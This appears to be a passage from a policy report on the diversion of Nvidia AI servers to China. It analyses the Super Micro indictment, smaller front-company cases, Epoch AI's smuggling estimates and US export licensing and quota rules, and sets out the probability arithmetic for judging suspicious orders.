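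Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Someone at Super Micro seems to have asked about the space, since the leases would be useful only if someone wanted to see them. If they date from the first audit, the compliance team was asking the right question months before BIS published its own red flag about power, cooling and space in May 2025. However, the team got its answer through people who had an interest in the sale.

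The August 2025 audit produced another warning sign, even if its count was accurate, because the 2,107 units it counted were in warehouses. At the same prices, they would have been worth $570 million to $860 million, and running them would have taken 27 to 38 MW. Hardware of that value loses roughly $10 million to $14 million a month over a five-year useful life.

An honest company may have to store servers because its building is late, but it is much harder to see why it would order more within days, as Company-1 allegedly did. The auditors were there to confirm that the servers had arrived. If they had also asked when the first thousand would be switched on and requested the site's electricity contract, a full warehouse would have counted against the customer. Instead, Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly.

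*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by The Star, cites people familiar with the matter who identified Company-1 as OBON Corp., a Bangkok company that helps lead Thailand's national AI effort. A seller could have pointed to that role as an innocent explanation for the orders. The same people said that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several end customers. Quartz (2026) notes that the indictment names neither OBON nor Alibaba and that American authorities have not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

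If Bloomberg is right, looking at the country alone would have been misleading. Thailand had little AI industry to explain $2.5 billion of servers, but a national AI programme, a common and often genuine reason for a sudden large order, could have explained why a company wanted them. The company would still have needed a building with about 100 MW of power to run them.

### Why the checks failed

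As Company-1's purchases rose, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Commerce Department officials also asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The controls were weakest at the decision to resume shipping. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed, and the sales of spring 2025 show that no earlier hold had lasted.

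Liaw would have been awkward for a compliance officer to overrule. Fortune (2026) describes him as a close confidant of Charles Liang, Super Micro's chief executive and fellow co-founder. Liaw had left after an accounting scandal in 2018, but returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. Permanently stopping Company-1's orders would have meant turning away a board member's customer that was becoming an important source of revenue.

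According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the alleged insiders and Company-1's executives gave Super Micro's staff documents that named Company-1 as the end user, in order to get the orders approved. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff to do the first audit. During the second, prosecutors say, a compliance employee was away from the site at entertainment paid for by the customer. They also allege that members of the scheme showed inspectors equipment that was not what it seemed in August and December 2025.

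A passed audit should reassure a seller only if a diverter would probably have failed it. In the invented example in the first section, an unexplained surge raised the chance of diversion to 29%, or odds of 40 to 98. Suppose that honest customers pass an independent audit 95% of the time and diverters pass 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the odds to 8 to 93, or a chance of about 8%, and the seller can reasonably ship. If insiders help diverters pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the odds only to 36 to 93, or a chance of 28%. The seller has then learned almost nothing from the audit, although its records show the same pass in both cases.

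Repeating the audit does not help much if the same people arrange it each time. A seller that treats three passes as independent evidence will become more confident than it should be. This is the same mistake as treating two overlapping warning signs as separate evidence, but with audits it makes a guilty customer look innocent.

The BIS inspection in December 2025 did not depend on Super Micro's staff in the same way, but it came at least seven months after the spring shipments, so even a fully successful inspection would have been too late to stop those servers. It could still have led investigators to the people responsible, and prosecutors brought charges within about three months.

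People outside the compliance team were worried too. In March 2025, a few weeks after Singapore charged three men over servers sent to Malaysia, the Company-1 executive sent Liaw a news article about alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to calm him and kept asking about orders. In August, one of the brokers sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. Gerut reports that Liaw replied with a string of sobbing-face emojis, and prosecutors say he carried on. If these messages are genuine, several people connected with the orders understood the danger, but none of them had both the wish and the authority to stop the shipments.

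Super Micro's accounting firm, EY, resigned in October 2024. The Justice Department was investigating the company's accounts at the time, and the company risked losing its stock-market listing. A special committee of the company also reviewed its export controls that year, after EY raised concerns about transactions that might involve Russia. The committee concluded that Super Micro appeared to have "a reasonable program for compliance", according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. A reviewer can confirm that a company has suitable procedures without learning whether a senior executive is getting around them.

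Super Micro had long needed such procedures. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting goods to Iran through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003, and paid about $455,000 in total to three agencies. BIS said at the time that the company's senior director of strategic sales knew or had reason to know of the embargo. None of the founders faced charges, and Super Micro had set up an export-control programme before the case ended. The sums were far smaller, but that case also involved a buyer in a permitted country that passed the goods on, and a sales executive who should have asked more questions.

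A separate case in Taiwan also involves insiders. In August 2026, prosecutors there indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to cover up exports of AI servers to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that they include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees. Two cases do not show how common insider involvement is, and schemes with insiders may be easier to prove because staff leave messages and company records behind. But the two cases are enough reason for a seller to be careful about relying on the word of the salesperson who brought in the customer.

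### A Thai order that did not go through

Checks worked better on another large order, in which an outside buyer allegedly named a false end user in Thailand. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English, an Atlanta businessman, ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained controlled Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accuse him and two partners of planning to send the chips to China, Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

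The Californian company that made the chips looked at the order again in February 2024. It tried but failed to verify the end user in Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and the purchase was never completed. English allegedly tried again that April, using a second Thai company and a signed end-user certificate to order 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

The comparison is imperfect, because it is unclear from the charges how much the size of the order mattered, and the group had no history with the seller. But it probably helped that, unlike in Company-1's case, the reviewer worked for a different company from the seller, and an unanswered question about the end user was enough to stop the order. Company-1 bought about 15 times as much over two years, although Super Micro's staff had doubts about it from 2024.

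### What Super Micro and Nvidia say

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. When the court unsealed the indictment, the company put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. Super Micro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* describes the alleged conduct as a breach of company policies and says the company is cooperating with the investigation. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) wrote that the company appeared to have been "a victim of the elaborate schemes" and that they had deceived its compliance team and federal authorities. The company's independent directors opened an investigation, and in August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

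The holds and audits support the claim that the compliance team acted in good faith, but they also show that the company had noticed something wrong. Under the export rules, what an employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, and both alleged insiders were senior. American courts sometimes make an exception for an employee who acts entirely against the employer's interests, but Super Micro received the revenue from these sales. If the government ever brings a case against the company, a court may have to decide how far it can separate itself from Liaw.

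Super Micro's shares fell by about a third in a single session after the charges became public, erasing more than $6 billion of market value, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than twice the total Company-1 had paid for its servers. The company would have been much better off losing the customer in 2024, but a sales executive deciding whether to lift a hold has different incentives.

Nvidia responded that it expects strict compliance from its partners at every level and will keep working with the government, Reuters reported. It has also called diversion "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems. Losing that support makes a large cluster harder to run. But Company-1 kept ordering for about two years, so if the servers went where prosecutors say, the buyers in China apparently thought they could manage without Nvidia's help.

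## Small orders through front companies: what the signal misses

Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian customer of Super Micro were foreign buyers whose orders grew fast enough for a seller to notice. In several other American cases, the buyer was a company in Florida, Texas or California, and no country's purchases rose visibly. Some of these buyers were suspicious in other ways, such as being in a business unrelated to computing. The known cases of this kind involved far less computing power than the two large ones, but that may be partly because investigators find large schemes more easily.

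### A real estate company in Florida

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, never took part in a real estate transaction. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used it as a front company, one that buys in its own name for a hidden buyer. They and two others allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

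Four hundred A100s would fill 50 eight-chip servers, and a large university could order that many without attracting attention. The group allegedly shipped through Malaysia and Thailand, where 50 servers would have been just as hard to notice. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 alone could have included several thousand AI servers.

The buyer's line of business was a much better clue, since a real estate company has no obvious use for 400 AI chips, just as the bakery in BIS's example has none for lasers. But Janford's alleged supplier was Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama and whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in the scheme. Anyone who sold chips to Raymond would have seen an electronics company buying electronics. An honest supplier would have had to ask Raymond who the next buyer was to discover the mismatch.

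A bank might also have noticed the group's unusual transactions. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. A Florida real estate company could plausibly receive money from foreign buyers, but it would have no obvious reason to pay a chip supplier.

Federal agents arrested all four men in November 2025 on charges that include conspiring to violate export controls. Each export violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Nvidia responded that "even small sales of older generation products on the secondary market" face strict review, ArcaMax reported. Such a review would do little if the supplier was part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege here.

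### A Texas company with no assets

The facts are firmer for Hao Global, a Houston company that pleaded guilty along with its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, on 10 October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $34,000 per chip, the average for Megaspeed's imports, that would be about 4,700 chips. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that reached China according to the plea deal.

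This order would not have stood out in national sales figures, because the United States is the largest market for AI chips. Nvidia's American billings in fiscal 2025 were nearly 400 times the value of Hsu's chips. A seller also needs no export licence to supply an American company inside the United States, although it is still barred from knowingly going ahead with a violation.

Hao Global's finances were the clearest warning. The local US attorney called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" and said that more than $50 million in funding came from companies and individuals tied to China (KEDT, 2025). A seller could have asked how such a company would pay for the chips and where it would install them. However, sellers usually check a customer's finances to make sure they will be paid, and payment in advance removes that concern.

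The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. The smuggling charge carries a maximum of ten years in prison. Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News.

Prosecutors also charged two other men in connection with the scheme. One of them, Benlin Yuan, ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company, so a seller that checked who owned the subsidiary would have found a parent company in Beijing. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States have leased or sold advanced AI chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Chinese ownership is a reason to ask where the chips will go, but many American subsidiaries of Chinese companies need computers for ordinary business.

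### Two California exporters

Earthmade Computer, based near Los Angeles, looked much more like a normal customer. According to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), its owner, Greg Lui, smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China. A grand jury indicted Lui on 29 September 2026 for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money, and agents arrested him two days later. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charges.

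Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, notes that Earthmade's website offers a wide range of servers and that the company appears to resell several Nvidia products. Its orders therefore fitted its line of business, so Earthmade would have passed a check that would have exposed Janford.

The indictment covers 2023 and 2024 and describes one purchase in detail. *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. By the first section's arithmetic, 27 H100 servers need about 0.34 MW, which many existing data centres could supply. At the same price, $300 million would buy nearly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips, which would need almost 14 MW. The capacity test would therefore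 have been unlikely to flag this order, but it could have flagged the total if the servers were all supposed to go to a few customers.

A reseller's total is harder to judge than an end user's, because a reseller can legitimately buy hundreds of servers that it will never run. The manufacturer has to know who the end users are and check with them. Lui and others allegedly gave American manufacturers false documents that named permissible end users and destinations. A manufacturer could have caught this by contacting the named users itself, using contact details that did not come from Earthmade.

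In March 2024, about two months after the order, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October of that year. BIS or the manufacturer might have stopped some of the later shipments if the official had passed the message to them.

A smaller Californian exporter, ALX Solutions, showed different signs. The Justice Department accuses Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of knowingly exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China through the company (*Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*). ALX began business shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the chips, PC Gamer reported, and its payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, not its declared customers. A supplier could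 have looked up the founding date, but the payments would have been visible mainly to ALX's bank.

### Small shipments in trade records

Public records also show much smaller shipments. C4ADS found 50 in Southeast Asian trade data, worth $13.4 million in total. They averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of a single eight-chip server. At that price, they would amount to about 50 servers with 400 chips. The shipments were spread over three years and across Vietnam, India and Malaysia, so nobody looking at monthly import figures would have noticed them.

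C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Falsely described servers do not appear in this count, so the 50 shipments probably over-represent exporters who were careless or did not expect anyone to check. The shipments show that diversion through these three countries happens, but they are not a reliable measure of its size.

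At the Chinese end of the trade, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* identifies contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 through which universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were often a small part of a larger contract for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products. One state research institute bought just four A100s. A dealer may have divided up a shipment of thousands, so a purchase of four chips in Beijing doesn't mean that the order placed abroad was just as small.

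### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese companies use remotely.

Epoch AI's first method starts with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have described, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers got there, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then lowers the total to allow for inaccurate reports and raises it to allow for cases that nobody has found.

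A simplified calculation shows that the estimate depends most on the assumed share of diversion that has been discovered. The midpoints of the ranges are about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed, and the other cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 80% of what is reported is accurate, which leaves about 153,000. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all diversion, the true total is four times as large, or about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method.

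Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumed detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has been discovered. Epoch AI puts it at about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 190,000, very close to the method's published range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The 25% figure is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

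The second method starts from sellers inside China, where it is legal to sell the restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds the 18% of chips that it thinks bypass these sellers. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers with 204 to 12,000 chips each. Middle values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips give 120,000 chips, or nearly 150,000 with the addition. The full calculation for 2024 and 2025 gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

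Epoch AI combined the two results, giving more weight to the first because several of its cases come from indictments with specific quantities. The results roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring because they use mostly different evidence. But both ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one median were twice the other.

Earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used their figure to project 2025, and the two years together come to about 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher, but its chip count is only 23% higher, because it assumes that smugglers brought in more of the newest and most powerful chips. Zakaria and Epoch AI both built on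 Grunewald and Fist's work, so the three estimates are not independent.

### Two customers and most of the known volume

Super Micro's customer accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of cases, and Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000. Together they make up 89% of the total. Janford's 400 older chips count as only 126 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.05%.

The concentration would remain even if the worst allegations were false. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, Super Micro's customer would account for 82% of the remainder, and for 70% even if only half of its servers went to China. Oreskovic reports that prosecutors now say one defendant in the Super Micro case financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, so Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. Even if every Megaspeed chip in the list were a duplicate, the Super Micro customer's share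 would still be 82%. Earthmade's servers became public after Epoch AI compiled its list. If they held H100s, adding them would lower the original 89% only to about 87%.

If the known cases are typical, sellers and officials should spend most of their effort on the largest customers. A thorough check of two buyers could have affected more computing power than thousands of checks on companies like Janford. The 2023 comparison of bulk purchases with purchases through many shell companies suggested that large schemes also have a cost advantage.

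However, the listed cases are the ones that someone found, and larger schemes are easier to find. A large customer fills warehouses, appears in trade records, and involves many people who may talk. Large orders also attract checks. One broker's $120 million order, for about 2,400 chips, was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, according to a news report that Epoch AI cites. A company that buys 27 servers at a time is less likely to be inspected.

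Suppose, purely for illustration, that investigators find half of the computing power that large schemes divert but only 5% of what smaller ones divert. The 252,000 known H100-equivalents from large schemes would then imply a true total of 504,000, and the 30,000 from smaller ones would imply 600,000. Large schemes would account for 46% of diverted computing power, compared with 89% in the known cases. The combined total of 1.1 million is well within Epoch AI's range, so its estimate doesn't rule out this scenario.

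High prices in China also weaken the argument that the extra cost of small orders deters diverters. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell there for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A diverter who gets 20% less computing per dollar by buying in small lots can still make a good profit at such prices. If sellers examine only large orders, some diverters will probably accept the extra cost.

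Still, very small schemes are unlikely to account for most of the undetected volume. Epoch AI's median estimate exceeds the total of the known cases by 378,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how many undiscovered schemes of each size would make up that difference.

| Scheme | Size in H100-equivalents | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | 126 | 3,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | About 210 |
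| Earthmade, if its servers held H100s | About 8,500 | About 44 |
| Super Micro's customer | About 141,000 | Fewer than 3 |

Three thousand front companies like Janford would be hard to run without many more arrests. Forty-four dealers like Earthmade are easier to imagine, because prosecutors say Earthmade operated for about two years, and the charges came nearly two years after that. Watching for large orders may therefore be weakest at catching medium-sized resellers, whose purchases look normal individually but add up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

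Reports from Chinese markets don't show whether the chips sold there were bought abroad in many small orders or in a few large ones that dealers divided up. American reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Many handled only dozens of chips a month, although some described orders for hundreds or thousands. If investigators recovered enough chips in China, matching the serial numbers to the manufacturers' sales records could show which customer first bought each chip and how large the order was.

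## Large orders with a legitimate explanation

Buyers in a country with little AI industry can lawfully place large orders for AI chips. In 2025 and 2026 the American government approved tens of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips for projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Armenia. Any of these orders would look unusual compared with the country's past purchases, but officials examined the buyers before the chips shipped. An Indonesian order raised a different problem, because the chips reportedly stayed in Jakarta while a company in Shanghai used them.

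### Abu Dhabi and Armenia

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, to run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it. The first project on the site, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW data centre for OpenAI and its partners, with 200 MW due to open in 2026. As part of the deal, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

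In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's newest AI chip. It gave the same allowance to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Both approvals came with security and reporting requirements. Nvidia sells the GB300 in 72-chip racks that each draw roughly 135 kW, so G42's allowance would fill about 490 racks and need about 80 MW, including cooling. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be more than enough to run them.

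G42 would have failed a simple test of past conduct, because its work with Huawei and other Chinese companies had worried American officials. It later agreed to remove Chinese equipment. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies gave binding security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft also runs its own data centres in the Emirates, where it plans to spend $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. By late 2025, it had licences for chips there equivalent to about 82,000 Nvidia A100s.

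Armenia is a harder case for judging orders by country. It has about three million people, and in 2023 BIS blacklisted companies there in its campaign against re-exports to Russia. In June 2025 a cloud company called Firebird announced a $500 million AI data centre in Armenia with the government's support. Armenia and the United States signed a memorandum on AI and semiconductors that August, and the United States licensed the first chips in November. In February 2026 it approved about 41,000 more GB300s, for a total of around 50,000, and the planned investment rose to $4 billion.

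By the same arithmetic, 50,000 GB300s would need nearly 120 MW with cooling. Armenia's power stations produce about 1 GW on average, so Firebird would use more than a tenth of the country's electricity. The grid operator would have to plan for that load years ahead. A seller could therefore check the order with one or two phone calls, which would be harder in a country with hundreds of data centres.

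In 2023, Grunewald and Aird thought a large order from Kazakhstan would stand out. In November 2025, Kazakhstan announced a $2 billion agreement for Nvidia's chips, so the old country ratings had gone out of date in little more than two years. But an agreement or an allowance does not show how many chips have arrived. If a buyer cites a national programme, the seller still has to ask whether it covers that buyer and how much of the allowance other orders have used.

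### Conditions agreed in advance

All four countries are in groups for which AI chips need an American licence. The November 2026 rule restored this requirement, according to Morrison Foerster. A seller there does not have to decide alone whether an order is too large. The licence application names the end user and the quantity, and BIS can attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips, before approving the sale.

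The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also approve a data centre instead of each shipment to it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes an October 2024 change that opened the "validated end-user" programme to data centres in certain countries. Once an operator meets strict physical and computer security requirements, American exporters can ship to it under a general authorisation. BIS wrote that advanced chips could go to "highly trusted environments" even in countries where such exports normally need a licence.

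These approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald note. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require such logs. Megaspeed's capacity gap of about 50,000 chips became public only after journalists compared customs records with Nvidia's site counts. If Megaspeed had been required to report its inventory, it would have had to explain the gap within months or submit a false report to the government.

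Agreements between governments add another incentive to prevent diversion. A state that has received 35,000 chips and wants several hundred thousand more could lose the later deliveries if the first chips go missing. But the US government also has investments and diplomatic ties at stake, which may make it reluctant to punish a partner. The conditions in these agreements are much more effective if an independent inspector can check compliance.

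### Quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to set conditions of this kind for the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorted countries into three tiers. The first held close allies, and the third held Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. All other countries were in the second tier, where each had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The quota was to last until the end of 2027, and a government could double it by making certain commitments to the United States.

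The table converts the main limits into numbers of chips, using about 15,800 TPP for an H100 and 36,000 for a B200. The last row is the threshold for remote access in the November 2026 rule.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per end user per year (2025) | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country quota (2025) | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Country quota after doubling (2025) | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
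| Remote use by Chinese and certain other companies (2026) | 12 million | 760 | 330 |

Because the quota counted performance instead of chips, a country could not get more computing power from it by buying newer models. The quota could also run out quickly. If Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 consisted entirely of AI servers, they could have used up a country's whole quota in that one month.

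The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in a set of questions and answers that chips for approved data centres did not count against the host country's quota. Chips bought under an ordinary licence used up part of the quota, but a company that BIS had approved as a validated end user received a separate allowance. The quota therefore mainly limited buyers that had not passed the security review, and gave them a good reason to seek approval.

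Small orders had a separate exception. *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per end user per calendar year, far less than is needed to train the most advanced AI models. A buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the limit, and sales through distributors did not qualify, probably because a distributor often does not know the end user. Still, thirty buyers at the limit could together have received slightly more than a full country quota. This might have attracted a diverter with enough front companies, although each company would have needed a direct seller and a plausible use for its chips.

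A quota catches large orders without anyone having to prove they are suspicious. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would have exceeded even a doubled quota, so BIS would have had to review the company or refuse some of its purchases. But a quota applies equally to honest buyers and diverters. If a diverter uses 20,000 chips of a country's quota in the first year, an honest cloud company may find none left in the second.

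In May 2025, BIS said that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it, according to Reed Smith (2025). The government's view was that the rule held back innovation, was too complex and harmed diplomatic relations, as Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains. It was not formally repealed until the November 2026 rule.

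The law firm wrote in 2025 that the administration had hinted at a simpler replacement that would consider partners the old rule had disadvantaged, especially the Gulf states, India, Israel and the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia got their own agreements and licences. Southeast Asia fared worse, since four of the five countries on which BIS imposed new licence requirements in 2026 belong to ASEAN.

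The 2026 rule controls orders from those five countries through licences rather than a national quota. A buyer with a good case may therefore get more chips than the old quota would have allowed, but it cannot know in advance how many. The rule's one new numerical limit concerns the people who use the chips, and the best-known example of such use comes from Indonesia.

### The chips in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and scientific research. In 2025 it arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips owned by Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. According to PC Gamer, which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation, Indosat paid around $100 million for 32 GB200 server racks. The seller was Aivres, the Californian server builder that also supplied most of Megaspeed's chips. Indosat bought the servers after Aivres had helped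 it find INF as a client.

PC Gamer wrote that the racks reached China in October 2025, but the chips reportedly stayed in a Jakarta data centre. The Jakarta account fits the other facts much better. Indosat bought the machines to serve a client, and lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with American rules, which they would be very unlikely to have said about an unlicensed shipment of Blackwells to Shanghai.

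The order would have passed most of the tests in earlier sections. A telecoms company is a plausible owner of a data centre. At roughly 120 kW per rack, the 32 racks would need just under 5 MW with cooling, half the level at which BIS tells sellers to look more closely at a site. Indonesia had about 468 MW of installed data-centre capacity in October 2026 and more than 1.5 GW under construction (Juwita, 2026, *Business players warn against confining data centers to industrial estates*). Indosat's racks would use about 1% of the installed capacity. An inspection to count the chips, or a software check of their location, would have found nothing wrong.

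One red flag from the May 2025 guidance did apply, because Indosat could not affirm that its users were headquartered outside China. But Aivres would have learned nothing new by asking, because the user was INF, whose representatives had taken part in the negotiations. The legal question was whether INF's use was forbidden. INF said it did no research with military applications, and the export rules largely did not cover ordinary commercial rental.

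If INF had bought the same racks through an Indonesian subsidiary, the sale would have needed a licence under the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Until November 2026, INF could use the same chips in the same building without a licence by renting them.

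Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, defended the arrangement by saying that American and Chinese customers face the same regulation in Indonesia. Thea Kendler, the former BIS official, said the AI Diffusion Rule would have given Washington a chance to scrutinise the customer. The order would have needed a licence because it was roughly three times the limit for small orders, though it used only about a tenth of a country's quota.

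The United States can also respond more easily to a rental than to smuggling. If Washington bans a rental, Indosat can cut off INF's access the same day and keep the chips, whereas a smuggled server is hard to recover from a Chinese data centre. This advantage is smaller for AI training, because a company that has finished training a model on rented chips can copy the model and take it home before its access is cut off.

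### The rental rules since November 2026

Indosat's 2,300 chips are about seven times the new threshold for remote use by companies from China and other embargoed countries, so a similar new order would need a licence if INF could use all of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

The requirement also covers changes of use. Suppose a data centre in Jakarta buys chips to serve Indonesian banks and a year later rents them to a Shanghai company. The operator then needs a licence, even though the original sale did not. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original transaction. A seller therefore cannot rule out a later use that requires a licence by checking the first customer.

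Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see in online shops and on social media, are exempt. INF's work in finance and science does not obviously qualify for this exemption.

The legality of the older rentals has also become less certain. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements in the rule about earlier data centres with Chinese users "contestable". A data-centre company that relied in 2025 on BIS's old opinions about remote access may now have to defend itself.

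### The cost of false alarms

As more countries build data centres, unexplained surges become a weaker sign of diversion. The example in the first section assumed that a surge accompanies 60% of diverted orders and 3% of honest ones, which gave a 29% chance that an order accompanied by a surge was diverted. Suppose surges instead accompany 15% of honest orders, because many governments have started AI programmes and many new cloud companies have found investors. If the other numbers stay the same, the chance of diversion falls to about 8%.

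Of 10,000 large orders, 200 are still diverted, and 120 of those come with a surge. But 1,470 of the 9,800 honest orders now come with one too, so only 120 of the 1,590 orders with a surge, or about 8%, are diverted. A seller that questions every such buyer will question about twelve honest customers for each diverter, up from between two and three before.

The case for diversion therefore depends more on further evidence. In the original example, a second, independent sign that was ten times as likely with diversion as without it raised the chance of diversion to 80%. Here the same sign raises it to only 45%, so a seller who refused such orders would be wrong slightly more often than right.

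Evidence in the buyer's favour is more useful. Suppose that 90% of honest buyers can show a confirmed electricity contract for a site that fits the order, and that 15% of diverters can too, because some of them rent a real building to look legitimate. Such a contract would lower the chance of diversion from 8% to a little over 1%, below the 2% that applied before the seller noticed the surge. It would not show whether a Chinese company will rent the chips, so the seller would have to ask about that separately.

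### Fairness to newer and poorer buyers

The main objection to judging orders by country is that it penalizes honest buyers for other people's conduct. A company in a country without an AI industry has no purchase history, and the seller may not know its lenders. Both are normal for a newcomer. If sellers refuse orders for these reasons, countries that start late will find it hard to catch up, and their lack of an AI industry will keep making their orders look suspicious.

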